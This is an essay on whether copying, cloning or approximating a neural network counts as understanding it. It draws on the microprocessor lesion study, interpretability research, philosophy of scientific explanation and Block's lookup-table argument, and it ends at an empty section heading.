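# Understanding a neural network's behaviour versus reproducing it

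## Copying a network and understanding it

An artificial neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as a photograph or a passage of text, into an output, such as a label or a next word, through a long series of simple arithmetic steps. Programmers write the steps, but an automatic training procedure sets the numbers used in them, and large networks have billions of these numbers. Anyone who has the numbers can copy the network exactly and get the same outputs. People can also imitate a network with a second one, approximate it with something simpler, or rebuild a piece of it by hand, and researchers have offered each of these as evidence that they understand the network. Whether the evidence is good depends on what understanding requires beyond reproduction, a question partly for the philosophy of science and partly for experiment.

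### The microprocessor study

Someone can copy a system perfectly without understanding how it works, and the best-known demonstration uses a computer chip. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) studied the MOS 6502, the processor in early Apple, Commodore and Atari machines, as neuroscientists study a brain. An earlier project, Visual6502, had removed the chip's casing with acid, photographed the silicon under a microscope and worked out how its 3,510 transistors connect. From that wiring diagram and the known behaviour of a single transistor, the project built a simulator accurate enough to run Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. A person can run the simulator without knowing what an adder or a register is.

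Jonas and Kording could therefore record every transistor and wire without noise and alter any of them, which no neuroscientist can do with a brain. They disabled the transistors one at a time, by forcing each permanently on, and checked whether each of three games still drew its first frame. Disabling any of 1,565 transistors made no difference, while disabling any of 1,560 others stopped all three games. Another 186 each stopped only one game. The chip has no transistors dedicated to a particular game. Its transistors serve simple functions such as addition, and each game happens to depend on a somewhat different set of them as it starts up. A researcher following the usual logic of lesion studies would wrongly conclude that some of the 186 are specific to Donkey Kong.

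The other analyses also gave misleading or incomplete results. When the researchers plotted transistors' switching rates against the brightness of the last pixel drawn, a few transistors seemed strongly tuned to brightness, but none of the examples shown had any direct connection with it. The researchers also tried Granger causality, a statistical method that counts one signal as a cause of another if the first signal's past helps to predict the second's future. It correctly identified an influence of the registers (the chip's small internal stores) on the accumulator, where results of arithmetic collect, but in Pitfall it missed the accumulator's influence on the registers. Compressing the activity of all the transistors into six signals recovered the chip's clock and its read-write signal, but identifying these does little to explain how the chip processes information.

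The analyses failed to recover standard undergraduate material. The chip reads an instruction from memory, decodes it, carries it out on the contents of its registers, and goes on to the next. Its arithmetic unit contains adders, which are made of logic gates, which are made of transistors. A student who has learned this can state how each module's outputs depend on its inputs, and often knows several other ways to build the same module. Knowing these alternatives shows that the student can tell which details the function depends on and which could have been different.

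The result is narrower than its reputation suggests. Jonas and Kording blamed the methods and never suggested that the chip was impossible to understand. Their lesions would have been much more informative if they had controlled which code the chip was running, or had known that processors contain adders and looked for them. They also warned against generalising from processors to brains. Still, the chip was in many respects easier to study than a brain, with one type of transistor, no noise and a clear hierarchy, and the methods failed to explain it even with an exact simulation and complete data.

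### Weights, activations and training

Neural networks put researchers in much the same position, except that no engineer has the textbook answer. A network consists of layers of units that researchers call neurons. A typical neuron takes in numbers *x*₁, *x*₂, …, *x*ₙ, multiplies each by a weight, adds the products together with a constant *b*, and passes the total through a fixed function *f*:

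*a* = *f*(*w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ + *b*)

The result *a* is the neuron's activation, which later layers take as input. After training, the weights stay fixed while the activations change with each input.

Training usually starts from random weights. The training program runs the network on examples, measures how far its outputs are from the desired ones, calculates which small change to each weight would reduce the error, makes those changes and repeats. Developers choose the data, the layout of the network (its architecture), the measure of error and the rule for updating the weights, but nobody decides what a particular weight is for. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) point out in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that developers need only design the training process, and that they almost never understand the mechanisms it produces. These mechanisms can be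 odd; for example, some image classifiers identify a fish partly by the fingers of the angler holding it.

A researcher with full access to a network can read every weight, record every activation on any input, change any of these values and rerun the network as often as needed. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) notes that people who study brains and people who study networks face many of the same problems, since both have to explain a system built for performance, not transparency. *The Giant Hippocampus* (2026) applies the verdict on the microprocessor study directly to AI, arguing that current tools map correlations in networks without any prior theory of how the networks are organised. The point about theory is fair, and Jonas and Kording made it themselves. But the claim about correlations is too broad, because the tools include activation patching, which tests cause and effect by replacing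 an internal value and observing how the output changes. Like the lesions on the chip, these experiments can be hard to interpret.

### A short recipe and a long result

Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, argued that the difficulty may have a more fundamental cause than the choice of tools. Fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects. Students learn what those lines do and can roughly predict the effect of changing them. The trained network has millions of weights, and although a researcher can inspect every one, nobody can explain how the network tells a cat from a dog except by pointing to the weights and the arithmetic.

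Lillicrap and Kording's explanation is based on compressibility. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, yet a player who follows three rules can never lose. For the board game Go, they assume about 800 moves with 100 possibilities at each, which gives 100⁸⁰⁰ = 10¹⁶⁰⁰ reasonably probable games, and nobody has found a short set of rules for playing it perfectly. A fact that eliminated half of those games would leave 5 × 10¹⁵⁹⁹, which is no real progress. After any small number of rules, the remaining rules still hold a lot of information about how to play better, and a network that plays Go well has to store that information in its weights. Recognising objects is similar because much of the relevant knowledge consists of particular facts that can't be derived from a general principle, such as that balloons are made of rubber or foil and that children and clowns often hold them.

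The paper argues that people understand only what they can state compactly, and that a network which performs well in a complicated domain must hold a great deal of information that cannot be stated compactly. It infers that no short description of the trained network could perform as the network does. The recipe for making the network does have a short description, consisting of the architecture, the measure of error, the learning rule and a pointer to the data. As evidence, the paper cites distillation, in which researchers train a small network to imitate a larger one. By 2019, distillation had not readily produced classifiers for ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, with fewer than about 100,000 adjustable numbers, and people could not understand the small networks either.

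The demand for compactness is the part most open to doubt. Nobody can compress a dictionary to a page, but a reader who knows how its entries are ordered can find any word and correct a mistaken definition. A description of a network might likewise be very long and still usable. Understanding the code that produces a network also differs from understanding the trained network. The same code trained on different data gives a network that behaves differently, so the code alone is not enough to predict what a particular network does with a strange input. Lillicrap and Kording are themselves tentative. They allow that an "intermediate language" for describing trained networks may turn up, and they say it would let people write a powerful image recogniser or Go player directly, without training.

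Newer work has changed what is known about the parts of a network more than what is known about the whole. Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an informal essay published by the AI company Goodfire in October 2026, estimated that about 90% of "neuron poles" (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation) in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job. A 2023 OpenAI project that Cammarata had started found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable in an older model. The 90% figure comes from preliminary audits, and Cammarata says it depends on the threshold for what counts as one job. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), from a fellowship programme at the AI company Anthropic, also reports that single neurons are easier to interpret than earlier work assumed.

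The length of a whole model's description is a separate question. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, kept only the 320 most active of the 4,096 neurons in the parts of a model in use at each step, and the model's prediction error rose by 2.9%. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) held 23 open models to the same 2.9% limit. In all four families of conventional models tested, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons at each step, but a larger number of them. The largest model in Google's Gemma 3 family needed about twenty times as many as the smallest.

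One critic of the essay, Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, estimated that researchers understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's internals, according to a *Media Monitor* (2026) summary of MIT Technology Review's reporting. This figure conflicts with Cammarata's 90% less than it appears to. A neuron's label describes what makes it fire, but explaining a model's answer requires describing how thousands of neurons act together. Similarly, correctly labelling every transistor would not have been enough for Jonas and Kording to work out the instruction cycle.

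### Five kinds of reproduction

The *target network* is the network that someone claims to understand. A *reproduction* is anything that produces all or part of the target network's output, by any method. Reproductions differ in what they have to match.

| Reproduction | What it is | What has to match | What may differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy of the weights | The same numbers in the same architecture | Everything | Nothing |
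| Behavioural clone | A second system trained or built to give the same outputs | The outputs | Everything inside |
| Surrogate model | A simpler model fitted to the target network and studied in its place | The outputs, approximately, often for a limited range of inputs | Everything inside, and the outputs elsewhere |
| Replacement model | The target network with some parts swapped for more readable ones trained to imitate them | The remaining original parts, and what each new part passes on | The steps inside the new parts |
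| Circuit replication | A circuit rebuilt from a description of it and checked to see that it works | The behaviour, and the components and connections in the description | Whatever the description leaves out |

A *circuit* is a subset of a network's components and connections that a researcher claims produces a given behaviour. Goodfire's *replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism* is about how the language model GPT-2 completes a span of years with a later year rather than an earlier one. Previous researchers had partly worked out this small example.

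Matching more of a network is not evidence of understanding it better. Anyone who can copy a file can copy the network's weights and match it completely. A circuit replication may cover only one narrow behaviour, but making one requires a description to build from. The closeness of a match should therefore be considered separately from how the reproduction achieves it.

*Output fidelity* is how closely a reproduction's outputs match the target network's on a stated set of inputs. A clone that gives the same label as the target for 97 of 100 test photographs has a fidelity of 97% on those photographs, but its fidelity on others may differ. *Mechanistic faithfulness* is whether the reproduction gets its outputs by the same internal steps. Sharkey and colleagues mention a small network that learned modular addition (adding as on a clock face, where 9 plus 5 makes 2) using Fourier transforms,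 which turn numbers into waves. An ordinary program that adds and then subtracts 12 where necessary could match all of that network's outputs on a clock-face problem by an entirely different method.

To find out about a network's internal steps, researchers mostly rely on *intervention*, which means setting an input or an internal value by hand and observing what changes. Jonas and Kording did this when they forced a transistor on to see whether Donkey Kong would start. Without such checks, researchers can easily make a *map-territory error*, attributing to the network a feature that belongs only to a model of it. For example, someone might fit a short decision tree to an image classifier, see that the tree first splits on whether the animal has fins, and conclude that the classifier detects fins, when it may be detecting fingers. Cammarata has a related worry about much recent interpretability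 research, in which researchers train a more readable model to approximate the network, then study that model and usually ignore the original.

Definitions of understanding in the field do not settle how much a reproduction is worth. Sharkey and colleagues define it as the ability to use knowledge of a network's mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve other practical goals. Anyone with a copy of the weights can already predict the behaviour by running the copy, so only the knowledge of mechanisms separates understanding from copying in this definition, and that knowledge is hard to test. Jonas and Kording mention an engineer's standard, by which someone understands a part of a system if they can describe its inputs, outputs and transformation accurately enough for a synthetic part to replace it. But a part that an automatic procedure has adjusted until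 it fits would work just as well, and its maker might be unable to describe it. The maker of a reproduction must therefore add something before claiming to understand the target. This could be a description that people can follow, or evidence that the target and the reproduction respond alike to interventions. Philosophers of science have long disagreed about what understanding is, and not all of them would accept either as enough.

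## What philosophers of science mean by understanding

A researcher with a copy of a network's weights is in a position like that of Laplace's demon, an imaginary being that the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed. The demon knows every law of nature and the exact state of the universe at one moment, so it can calculate any past or future event. Salmon (1978), in *Why Ask, "Why?"?*, asked what more the demon would need in order to understand the world.

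### Explanation and prediction

On the view that dominated the mid-twentieth century, the demon would need nothing more. *Studies in the Logic of Explanation* (Hempel and Oppenheim, 1948) treats an explanation as an argument. Its premises state particular conditions and general laws, and its conclusion describes whatever needs explaining. The conclusion must follow logically from the premises, and the derivation must depend on a general law. The premises must also be true and testable by experiment or observation.

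Hempel and Oppenheim's first example is a thermometer plunged into hot water, whose mercury drops briefly before it rises. The glass warms and expands first, which leaves more room for the mercury, and then the mercury warms and expands more than the glass did. Anyone who knew the set-up and the laws of thermal expansion could have deduced the drop beforehand. They concluded that explanation and prediction have the same logical form and differ only in whether the event is already known when someone gives the argument.

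This symmetry thesis makes two claims, which Suchting (1967) examined separately: that every adequate explanation could have served as a prediction, and that every adequate predictive argument could serve as an explanation. The second claim would make a perfect predictor very nearly a perfect explainer, but it has not held up well against the standard counterexamples, which Salmon later collected in *Four Decades of Scientific Explanation*. If the sun stands at 45 degrees, a 10-metre flagpole casts a 10-metre shadow. Because light travels in straight lines, one can calculate either length from the other, and both calculations meet all the requirements. But the pole's height explains the shadow's length, and not the other way round. Similarly, a sharp fall in a barometer lets people predict a storm but does not explain it, since the state of the atmosphere causes both.

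The first claim also fails to hold up well, at least where chance is involved. Salmon's 1978 example is leukaemia among soldiers who watched an American atomic test at close range in 1957. Each soldier's chance of the disease was well below one in a hundred, so nobody could have predicted a particular case, but the radiation can explain it. Hempel and Oppenheim had deliberately set statistical laws aside, so Salmon's example limits their account more than it refutes it.

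Stephen Toulmin drew the same distinction from history in *Foresight and Understanding* (1961). Babylonian astronomers forecast eclipses from arithmetical patterns in their records, without a physical account of why the patterns held. The Ionian Greeks offered physical accounts but could forecast very little. Anaximander, for example, thought that the sun was an opening in a ring of fire and that an eclipse happened when the opening closed. The comparison shows that people can pursue prediction and explanation separately, but the Ionian theories were mostly wrong, so it would be too generous to say the Ionians understood the sky.

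### Causes and mechanisms

The flagpole and the barometer suggest that an explanation has to identify causes. James Woodward's version of this idea is the one closest to how researchers experiment on networks. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* (2023) sets it out, an explanation of why a quantity *E* has the value *e* needs three things:

1. a true causal generalisation, *E* = *f*(*C*), where some possible intervention on *C* would change *E*;
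2. a statement that *C* has the value *c*, from which, together with the generalisation, it follows that *E* = *e*;
3. correct information about how *E* would have differed if *C* had taken other values.

The third requirement means that an explanation must answer what Woodward calls what-if-things-had-been-different questions. An intervention is a change to *C* that can affect *E* only through *C*. Pushing a barometer's needle down by hand does not bring on a storm, so the reading does not explain the storm. The requirement also rules out irrelevant facts. A man who takes birth control pills would not have become pregnant without them, so the pills do not explain why he isn't pregnant.

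Woodward's account also allows some explanations to be better than others. According to Hooke's law, a spring pulls back with a force proportional to how far it is stretched, *F* = −*kX*. The law holds for moderate stretching but fails when the spring breaks. Newton's law of gravitation holds over a much wider range of changes, so it can be used to answer more questions about what would have happened if things had been different.

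None of this requires examining a system's internal parts. A clinical trial can establish that a drug causes recovery without showing how the drug works in the body. Craver (2006) argued in *When mechanistic models explain* that explaining what a system does requires describing its mechanism, meaning the parts that produce the behaviour, what each part does and how they are organised. Craver's main example is a set of equations that Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published in 1952 for the electrical pulse in a squid's nerve fibre. The equations predict many electrical properties of many kinds of neuron, but Hodgkin and Huxley insisted that the equations did not explain the pulse. Later researchers explained it by working out the mechanism in the nerve's membrane.

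Craver ranks models by how well they capture the mechanism. A *phenomenal* model only reproduces the relation between inputs and outputs, as Ptolemy's circles reproduced the paths of the planets. A *how-possibly* explanation describes parts and activities that could produce the behaviour, and a *how-actually* explanation describes the ones that do. Two sticks marked with logarithmic scales can multiply numbers, but most people do not multiply that way. *How-plausibly* models lie between how-possibly and how-actually explanations, and are consistent to some degree with what researchers already know about the parts. Craver also warns that words such as "encode", "process" and "represent" can stand in for an activity that nobody has identified, and that researchers who forget this have only an illusion of understanding. The warning applies to any report that a neuron "encodes" honesty.

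Suzuki and Sugawara (2026), in *Large Language Models as Modal Models in Linguistics*, use this ranking to assess what language models can reveal about human language. Some linguists have argued that children could not learn grammar without strong inborn constraints. A model that learns a grammatical pattern without those constraints is evidence against that claim, even if nothing inside it resembles a brain. To show how people actually learn grammar, a model would have to take in the same type of input as people, broadly predict their behaviour and have an internal structure that corresponds to human neural mechanisms. Suzuki and Sugawara find that current models fall short of this and place models on a continuum from how-possibly to how-actually. The same reasoning applies when the target is a neural network, since a program that matches the network's outputs shows one possible way of producing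 them.

Philosophers disagree about how much detail a mechanistic explanation needs. Craver's ideal is a description that includes every relevant part and activity, though he concedes that such a description would be "utterly unilluminating to human beings". Critics reply that leaving out detail can improve an explanation, and some go further and defend deliberate falsehoods (idealisations). Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, doubt that a network has one true division into parts. Biologists study organs, cells and molecules without treating any one level as the real mechanism, and Williams and colleagues think the best division of a network likewise depends on the purpose, such as controlling its outputs or detecting deception. This seems right about levels of description, but not every division is acceptable, because a description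 at any level can still get the causes wrong.

### What a person has to grasp

An explanation could meet Woodward's and Craver's requirements even if nobody had read it, so accounts of understanding add conditions on the person who has the explanation. In the best-known recent account, Henk de Regt's *Understanding Scientific Understanding* (2017), a scientific theory is intelligible to scientists if they can "recognize the qualitatively characteristic consequences" of it without performing exact calculations. For example, someone who thinks of a gas as a crowd of moving molecules can see that heating a sealed container will raise the pressure, because faster molecules hit the walls harder and more often. Understanding a phenomenon then means having an explanation of it that is based on an intelligible theory, fits the evidence and does not contradict itself. Meeting de Regt's criterion is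 sufficient for intelligibility, but he leaves room for other tests. Whether a theory meets the criterion also depends on scientists' training, so it can be intelligible to one generation of physicists but not to another.

De Regt developed the idea with Dennis Dieks, and they contrasted it with an oracle that predicts every observation perfectly without showing how. Chirimuuta (2018), in *Prediction versus Understanding in Computationally Enhanced Neuroscience*, links the idea to a similar point from the neuroscientists Peiran Gao and Surya Ganguli. They imagined a simulation of a brain circuit that is accurate down to the channels in each cell's membrane. If running the simulation were the only way to predict what the circuit does, they would hesitate to say they understood the circuit.

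Alison Hills describes grasping an explanation as a set of abilities. In the summary that Beisbart (2025), in *Digging deeper with deep learning*, gives, a person understands why *p* if they correctly believe that *q* explains *p* and can do six things. With the thermometer, *p* is that the mercury drops at first and *q* is that the glass expands before the mercury does. The person must be able to:

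1. follow someone else's explanation of the drop;
2. explain it in their own words;
3. infer the drop from the fact about the glass;
4. infer what would happen in a similar case, such as a tube made of something that hardly expands;
5. give the right explanation when told only of the drop;
6. give the right explanation when told of a slightly different result, such as a steady rise with no drop.

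A pupil who has memorised the sentence "the glass expands first" may believe something true and still fail on the fourth and sixth. Beisbart adds that the person should have some justification for accepting the explanation, which Hills does not require.

Daniel Wilkenfeld instead ties understanding to compression. As Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) describe his view in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, someone understands a series of observations if they have an explanation that is shorter than the data and can reproduce the data or predict more of it. For example, an equation and a starting position replace an endless record of an ideal pendulum's positions. But Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that a zip file is also shorter than the original and does not obviously help anyone understand it. They conclude that only compressions that help people understand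 count, which makes the account circular unless some other test, such as de Regt's or Hills's, picks them out.

Computer simulation made the gap between having a result and understanding it a practical problem. Paul Humphreys called a process *epistemically opaque* to a person at a given time if the person does not know all the elements that matter for knowledge of the process at that time. In *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, Kästner and Crook (2024) apply this idea to trained networks and stress that opacity depends on what someone knows and wants to find out, so a network's developer and its user may face different degrees of it. Humphreys also described a stronger form, *essential opacity*, in which the kind of being a person is prevents them from ever knowing all these elements. No human can follow a billion multiplications one by one, so large networks are essentially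 opaque to people at that level of detail. Whether they are opaque at every coarser level is an open empirical question.

In *Surprised by a Nanowire* (2006), Johannes Lenhard argued that people can do a lot with a simulation that remains opaque to them. The paper's example is a simulation in which a nickel tip touches a gold surface and then draws back, pulling out a wire of gold only a few atoms thick. The physicists had not expected the wire, and experiments later confirmed it. They could not see from the equations that it would form, but by varying the simulation and watching what happened, they learned how the material would behave and how to control it. Lenhard counted this as a pragmatic kind of understanding. It may even meet De Regt's criterion, since a researcher who has run a simulation often enough can develop a feel for its qualitative results.

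### Three objects compared

The accounts differ on whether the same reproduction counts as understanding. Suppose the clock-face network from the previous section handles the numbers 0 to 11, so that given 9 and 5 it outputs 2. One researcher has a copy of its weights, another has a lookup table that lists all 144 pairs of inputs with their outputs, and a third has a short correct algorithm. "Correct" is ambiguous, because adding the inputs and subtracting 12 where necessary gives every output correctly but is not the network's own wave method, so the table below treats the two algorithms separately.

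| Account | Copy of the weights | Lookup table | Add-and-subtract rule | The network's own wave method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hempel and Oppenheim | Passes, if a statement of how the machine computes counts as a law | Fails, since it contains no general law | Passes, if a regularity in one network counts as a law | Passes, on the same condition |
| Woodward | Answers questions about every input and part, without separating relevant factors from irrelevant ones | Answers questions about inputs only | Answers the same questions as the table | Answers questions about inputs and the main internal steps |
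| Craver | Includes every part, in more detail than anyone can use | Phenomenal model | How-possibly explanation | How-actually explanation |
| De Regt | Fails, since the researcher has to run it | Fails | Passes for the outputs, fails for the activations | Passes for a trained researcher |
| Wilkenfeld | Depends on the size of the task | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| Hills | Fails, since the researcher cannot explain the answer in their own words | Fails | Fails, since the network did not subtract 12 | Passes, if the researcher has the six abilities |

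Every account accepts the wave method, at least for someone able to use it. The lookup table does worst, although even it correctly answers some of Woodward's questions, such as what output 9 and 6 would have produced. The add-and-subtract rule does no better on those questions, but a person can hold it in mind and see at once, for instance, that swapping the two numbers makes no difference.

Craver, Hills and de Regt judge the add-and-subtract rule differently because they disagree about what needs explaining. The rule is a reasonable explanation of why 9 and 5 give 2 and not 3, because the network does add on a clock face, but it is false as an account of how the network arrives at 2. Craver and Hills reject the rule because they ask for the real reason, while de Regt can accept it until someone records activations that don't fit it. A researcher who expects the network to fail on unusual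 inputs has reason to side with Craver, since the rule doesn't show which internal step might go wrong.

Wilkenfeld's verdict on the copied weights depends on the size of the network. A clock-face network may easily have thousands of weights, in which case the 144-row table is the shorter description. For a language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 word pieces, a table covering only inputs of ten pieces would need 50,000¹⁰, or about 10⁴⁷, rows. Even a trillion weights would be a tiny fraction of that. A copy of a large model's weights would therefore be an excellent explanation of the model's behaviour if judged only as compression, although the person holding it may have learned nothing. The zip-file objection therefore matters most for large networks, which are the ones people most want to understand.

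The example of the weights also shows that understanding depends heavily on the person. A researcher can have a copy of the network and still not understand its behaviour. Hempel and Oppenheim's requirements cannot account for what the researcher lacks, because they do not refer to a person.

### Who has to understand

The sentence "this network is understood" leaves out who understands it. The omission was harmless while human scientists were the only candidates. But suppose an automated system studies a network and arrives at an explanation too long or too strange for any person to follow, and with it always correctly predicts how the network will respond to new inputs and interventions.

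The philosophical definitions give some support for saying that the network is then understood. De Regt's criterion refers to scientists and their skills, but it is hard to see why only human skills should count. An automated system could have all six of Hills's abilities. Human science already spreads its knowledge over many people and instruments. Crook and Kästner, in *Don't Fear the Bogeyman*, argue that scientific understanding draws on many distributed sources, and that a model which is hard to understand can still help scientists understand the brain. Suzuki and Sugawara describe linguists who go further, and think that theories of language may have to be complex and hard to grasp intuitively, so that insisting on elegant, interpretable ones could hold the subject back. If the same is true of networks, requiring an explanation that a person can follow might rule out the only true one.

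Beisbart's paper supplies the main opposing argument, although it asks whether using a network as a tool helps people understand things like the weather. For users to understand why a storm occurred, the network would have to contain an explanation of the storm, and they would have to accept that explanation and be able to use it. They typically don't know whether the network contains one, so they can do neither. People who receive only verdicts from an automated interpreter are in the same position. If the interpreter is reliable, they may know that the target network is safe to use, but they don't understand why.

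Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare a prediction without an explanation to an oracle's prophecy, which people can believe only for outside reasons, such as the oracle's past record. An automated interpreter with a good record would deserve some trust, but a record covers only the cases someone has checked. If the interpreter is itself a neural network, explaining why it is reliable again requires understanding a neural network.

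Crook and Kästner's argument does not fully answer this objection. The scientists they describe interpret the complex model and come to understand the brain better, whereas the people in the imagined case get only answers. Ayonrinde and Jaburi hope that the case will not arise. Their Principle of Explanatory Optimism is the conjecture that people can understand the algorithms by which networks generalise, and they argue that mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to explain networks by their internal mechanisms, is intractable without it. Lillicrap and Kording's argument from compressibility supports the opposite conclusion, and neither side has proved its case.

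It is more accurate to specify who or what understands the network each time. An automated system may understand a network while its operators only have good reason to rely on the system. In an intermediate case, the system writes out its explanation, and people can follow and test any part of it, but nobody can hold the whole in mind. They would then have Hills's abilities for each part, which is much more valuable than having only a verdict. However, they could all miss a fault in how the parts work together.

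Which of these is enough depends on who has to act on the explanation. Kästner and Crook cite Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, which requires the people overseeing a high-risk system to "properly understand the relevant capacities and limitations". An explanation that only a machine can follow would not by itself give them that understanding. But an overseer could learn a good deal about what a system can and cannot do from tests, without any account of its mechanism.

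## Why a perfect behavioural copy leaves the mechanism open

Tests show an overseer what a system does on the inputs tested. Running a *behavioural clone* that matched the target network on every possible input would answer any question about the target's outputs. The philosopher Ned Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), argued that such a copy could still work in an entirely different way, and that the difference can matter.

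### A machine that looks up its replies

Block's opponent defines intelligence as the capacity to reply sensibly to any series of remarks. This definition is based on the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a hidden person and a hidden machine and tries to tell them apart. Block argues against the definition in five steps.

1. There are only finitely many strings of sentences that a person could type in an hour.
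2. Some of these strings are conversations in which one party always replies sensibly. A large team with enough time could in principle list them all.
3. A simple machine could store the list. When the judge types sentence A, the machine finds the conversations that start with A, picks one at random and prints its second sentence, B. When the judge types C, it finds the conversations that start with A, B and C, prints the fourth sentence of one of them, and continues in this way.
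4. The machine can therefore reply sensibly to anything the judge might type, and the definition counts it as intelligent.
5. The machine is not intelligent, because it only searches a list and its programmers thought of every reply.

Block concluded that no capacity to give sensible replies is enough for intelligence, and that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the processing that produces it.

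An opponent will reject the fifth step. Block defends it with the story of Jones, who plays two chess grandmasters at once, moving second against one and first against the other. Jones copies each grandmaster's moves into the other game, so the two are playing each other. Anyone who saw only the moves would take Jones for a genius. The story shows that people already treat performance as misleading evidence when someone else did the thinking, but it does not show what kind of processing intelligence requires. Block admits he cannot say much about that.

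A researcher who wants to know how a network works does not need the fifth step. Whether or not the machine is intelligent, it searches a list, and a person answering the same questions does not. The transcripts alone would not show which had produced them. The table is also simpler to specify for a neural network than for a person. Block's programmers would need a psychological theory to work out exactly what a particular person would say, but the makers of a clone could fill in the table by running the network on every input, without any theory of the network.

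### The size of the table

Such a table would be impossibly large. A language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 word pieces, or tokens, that reads only 20 of them, about one sentence, has

50,000²⁰ = 5²⁰ × 10⁸⁰ ≈ 10⁹⁴

possible inputs. The observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms, so every atom would have to store about a hundred trillion entries. Block considered a figure of 10¹⁵⁰⁰ strings for an hour's conversation, and replied that the machine only has to be logically possible. A definition of intelligence is supposed to hold in every conceivable case, so one conceivable counterexample defeats it.

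This reply works against a definition of intelligence but is weaker against an empirical claim. If a real network replies sensibly to a large random sample of 20-token inputs, a researcher can rule out one mechanism, reading the replies from a complete list, because no physical system could store the list. Daniel Dennett suggested amending the definition so that an intelligent system must also avoid an exponential explosion of search. Block answered that this would concede the main point, because it adds a condition on what happens inside the system.

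Even if a lookup table is ruled out, many mechanisms could produce the same behaviour. Block describes a computer that calculates the path of every particle in a person's body, and another that simulates the person's neurons. Each would behave as the person does without storing a list of replies. Like the table, these machines are far beyond what anyone can build, so the practical question is whether the compact networks people do build can produce the same outputs through different internal mechanisms.

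### Two networks with one input-output law

He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The price of knowing how a network computes*, built a pair that does so exactly. Each network has four units that are either on or off, and all the units update together in steps. The first network is *recurrent*, meaning that its units feed back into one another. Each unit reads the other three and is supposed to turn on only if an odd number of them are on. The four units get this right with probabilities 0.78, 0.80, 0.83 and 0.85. The second network is a *feed-forward* chain, with no feedback. Its first unit flips a fair coin, and each later unit copies the one before it with a reliability of about 0.697.

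In both networks, the experimenter sets the first unit and reads an output two steps later, from the first unit of the recurrent network or the third unit of the chain. To see why the results agree, write +1 for a unit that is off and −1 for one that is on. A recurrent unit's next value *S* is then the product of the other three values, multiplied by a random sign *Z* that is −1 when the unit makes a mistake. After two steps, the starting values of units 2, 3 and 4 each appear twice in the product and cancel, while the starting value of unit 1 appears three times and survives:

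*S*₁(2) = *Z*₁(2) × *Z*₂(1) × *Z*₃(1) × *Z*₄(1) × *S*₁(0)

The sign of a unit with reliability *p* averages 2*p* − 1, so the product of the four signs averages 0.56 × 0.60 × 0.66 × 0.70 ≈ 0.155. The output therefore equals the input with probability (1 + 0.155)/2, or 57.8%. In the chain, the output equals the input if both copies are right or both are wrong. This happens with probability 0.697² + 0.303², also 57.8%. The match holds from all 16 starting states.

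The networks differ in *integrated information* (φ). To calculate φ, researchers divide a system into parts wherever the division does the least damage, and measure how much less the separated parts determine about the system's previous and following states than the whole system does. φ is 0.28 bits for the recurrent network and zero for the chain. One theory identifies φ with consciousness. Scientists dispute whether that theory is scientific, and He and colleagues do not take a side. They use φ because it is a precisely defined property of a network's mechanism, and the network's outputs do not determine it.

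The networks match only at the two-step delay, and an experimenter who read them after one step or three would find differences. However, He and colleagues prove that every recurrent network of this general type has a feed-forward twin for any delay the experimenter chooses. Their construction gives each time step its own layer of units, so a four-unit network followed for 100 steps needs a twin with 404 units, which is small compared with 10⁹⁴.

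### The price of a claim about mechanism

The same paper gives a general rule for what a finite experiment can establish. Let θ be the true mechanism, and let the claim be that some quantity computed from it, such as φ, is greater than a threshold. An action *a* consists of setting certain units, letting the network run and recording certain units. Under θ, the possible results of *a* have probabilities *P*ᶿₐ. The central quantity is

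*D*\*(θ) = max over *w* of [ min over θ′ of Σₐ *w*ₐ KL(*P*ᶿₐ ‖ *P*ᶿ′ₐ) ]

Here θ′ ranges over the mechanisms that would make the claim false (strictly, the minimum may be a limit that no single mechanism reaches), and *w*ₐ is the share of trials that use action *a*. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average evidence that one trial gives for θ over θ′ when θ is true. The experimenter picks the mix of trials that maximises *D*\*, the evidence per trial against whichever θ′ is hardest to tell from θ.

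Suppose a procedure must assert a false claim with probability at most α, and is certain to assert the true one eventually. Then it needs on average at least

log(1/α) / *D*\*

trials. With α = 0.05 the numerator is about 3, so a *D*\* of 0.01 means at least 300 trials and a *D*\* of 0.0001 means at least 30,000.

When *D*\* is zero, no number of trials can tell the two networks apart. Suppose an experimenter who can only set the input and read the output after two steps wants to test the claim that a network has a φ above zero. The claim is false of the chain, so a sound procedure may assert it at most 5% of the time on data from the chain. The recurrent network produces data with exactly the same probabilities, however many trials are run, so the procedure will assert the claim at most 5% of the time for that network too, even though it is true. The mechanism is therefore not *identifiable*,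 meaning that the available evidence fits more than one candidate explanation.

Recording a network's interior units quickly identifies its mechanism. In He and colleagues' example, recording one interior unit gives odds of 20 to 1 for the right network after about 17 trials, and recording all four units gives the same odds after about four. But partial recordings can still leave the mechanism open. With one unit unrecorded, one-step recordings fit mechanisms whose φ differs by up to 1.13 bits, and the largest possible φ for four units is 1.21 bits.

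### Trained networks with equal scores

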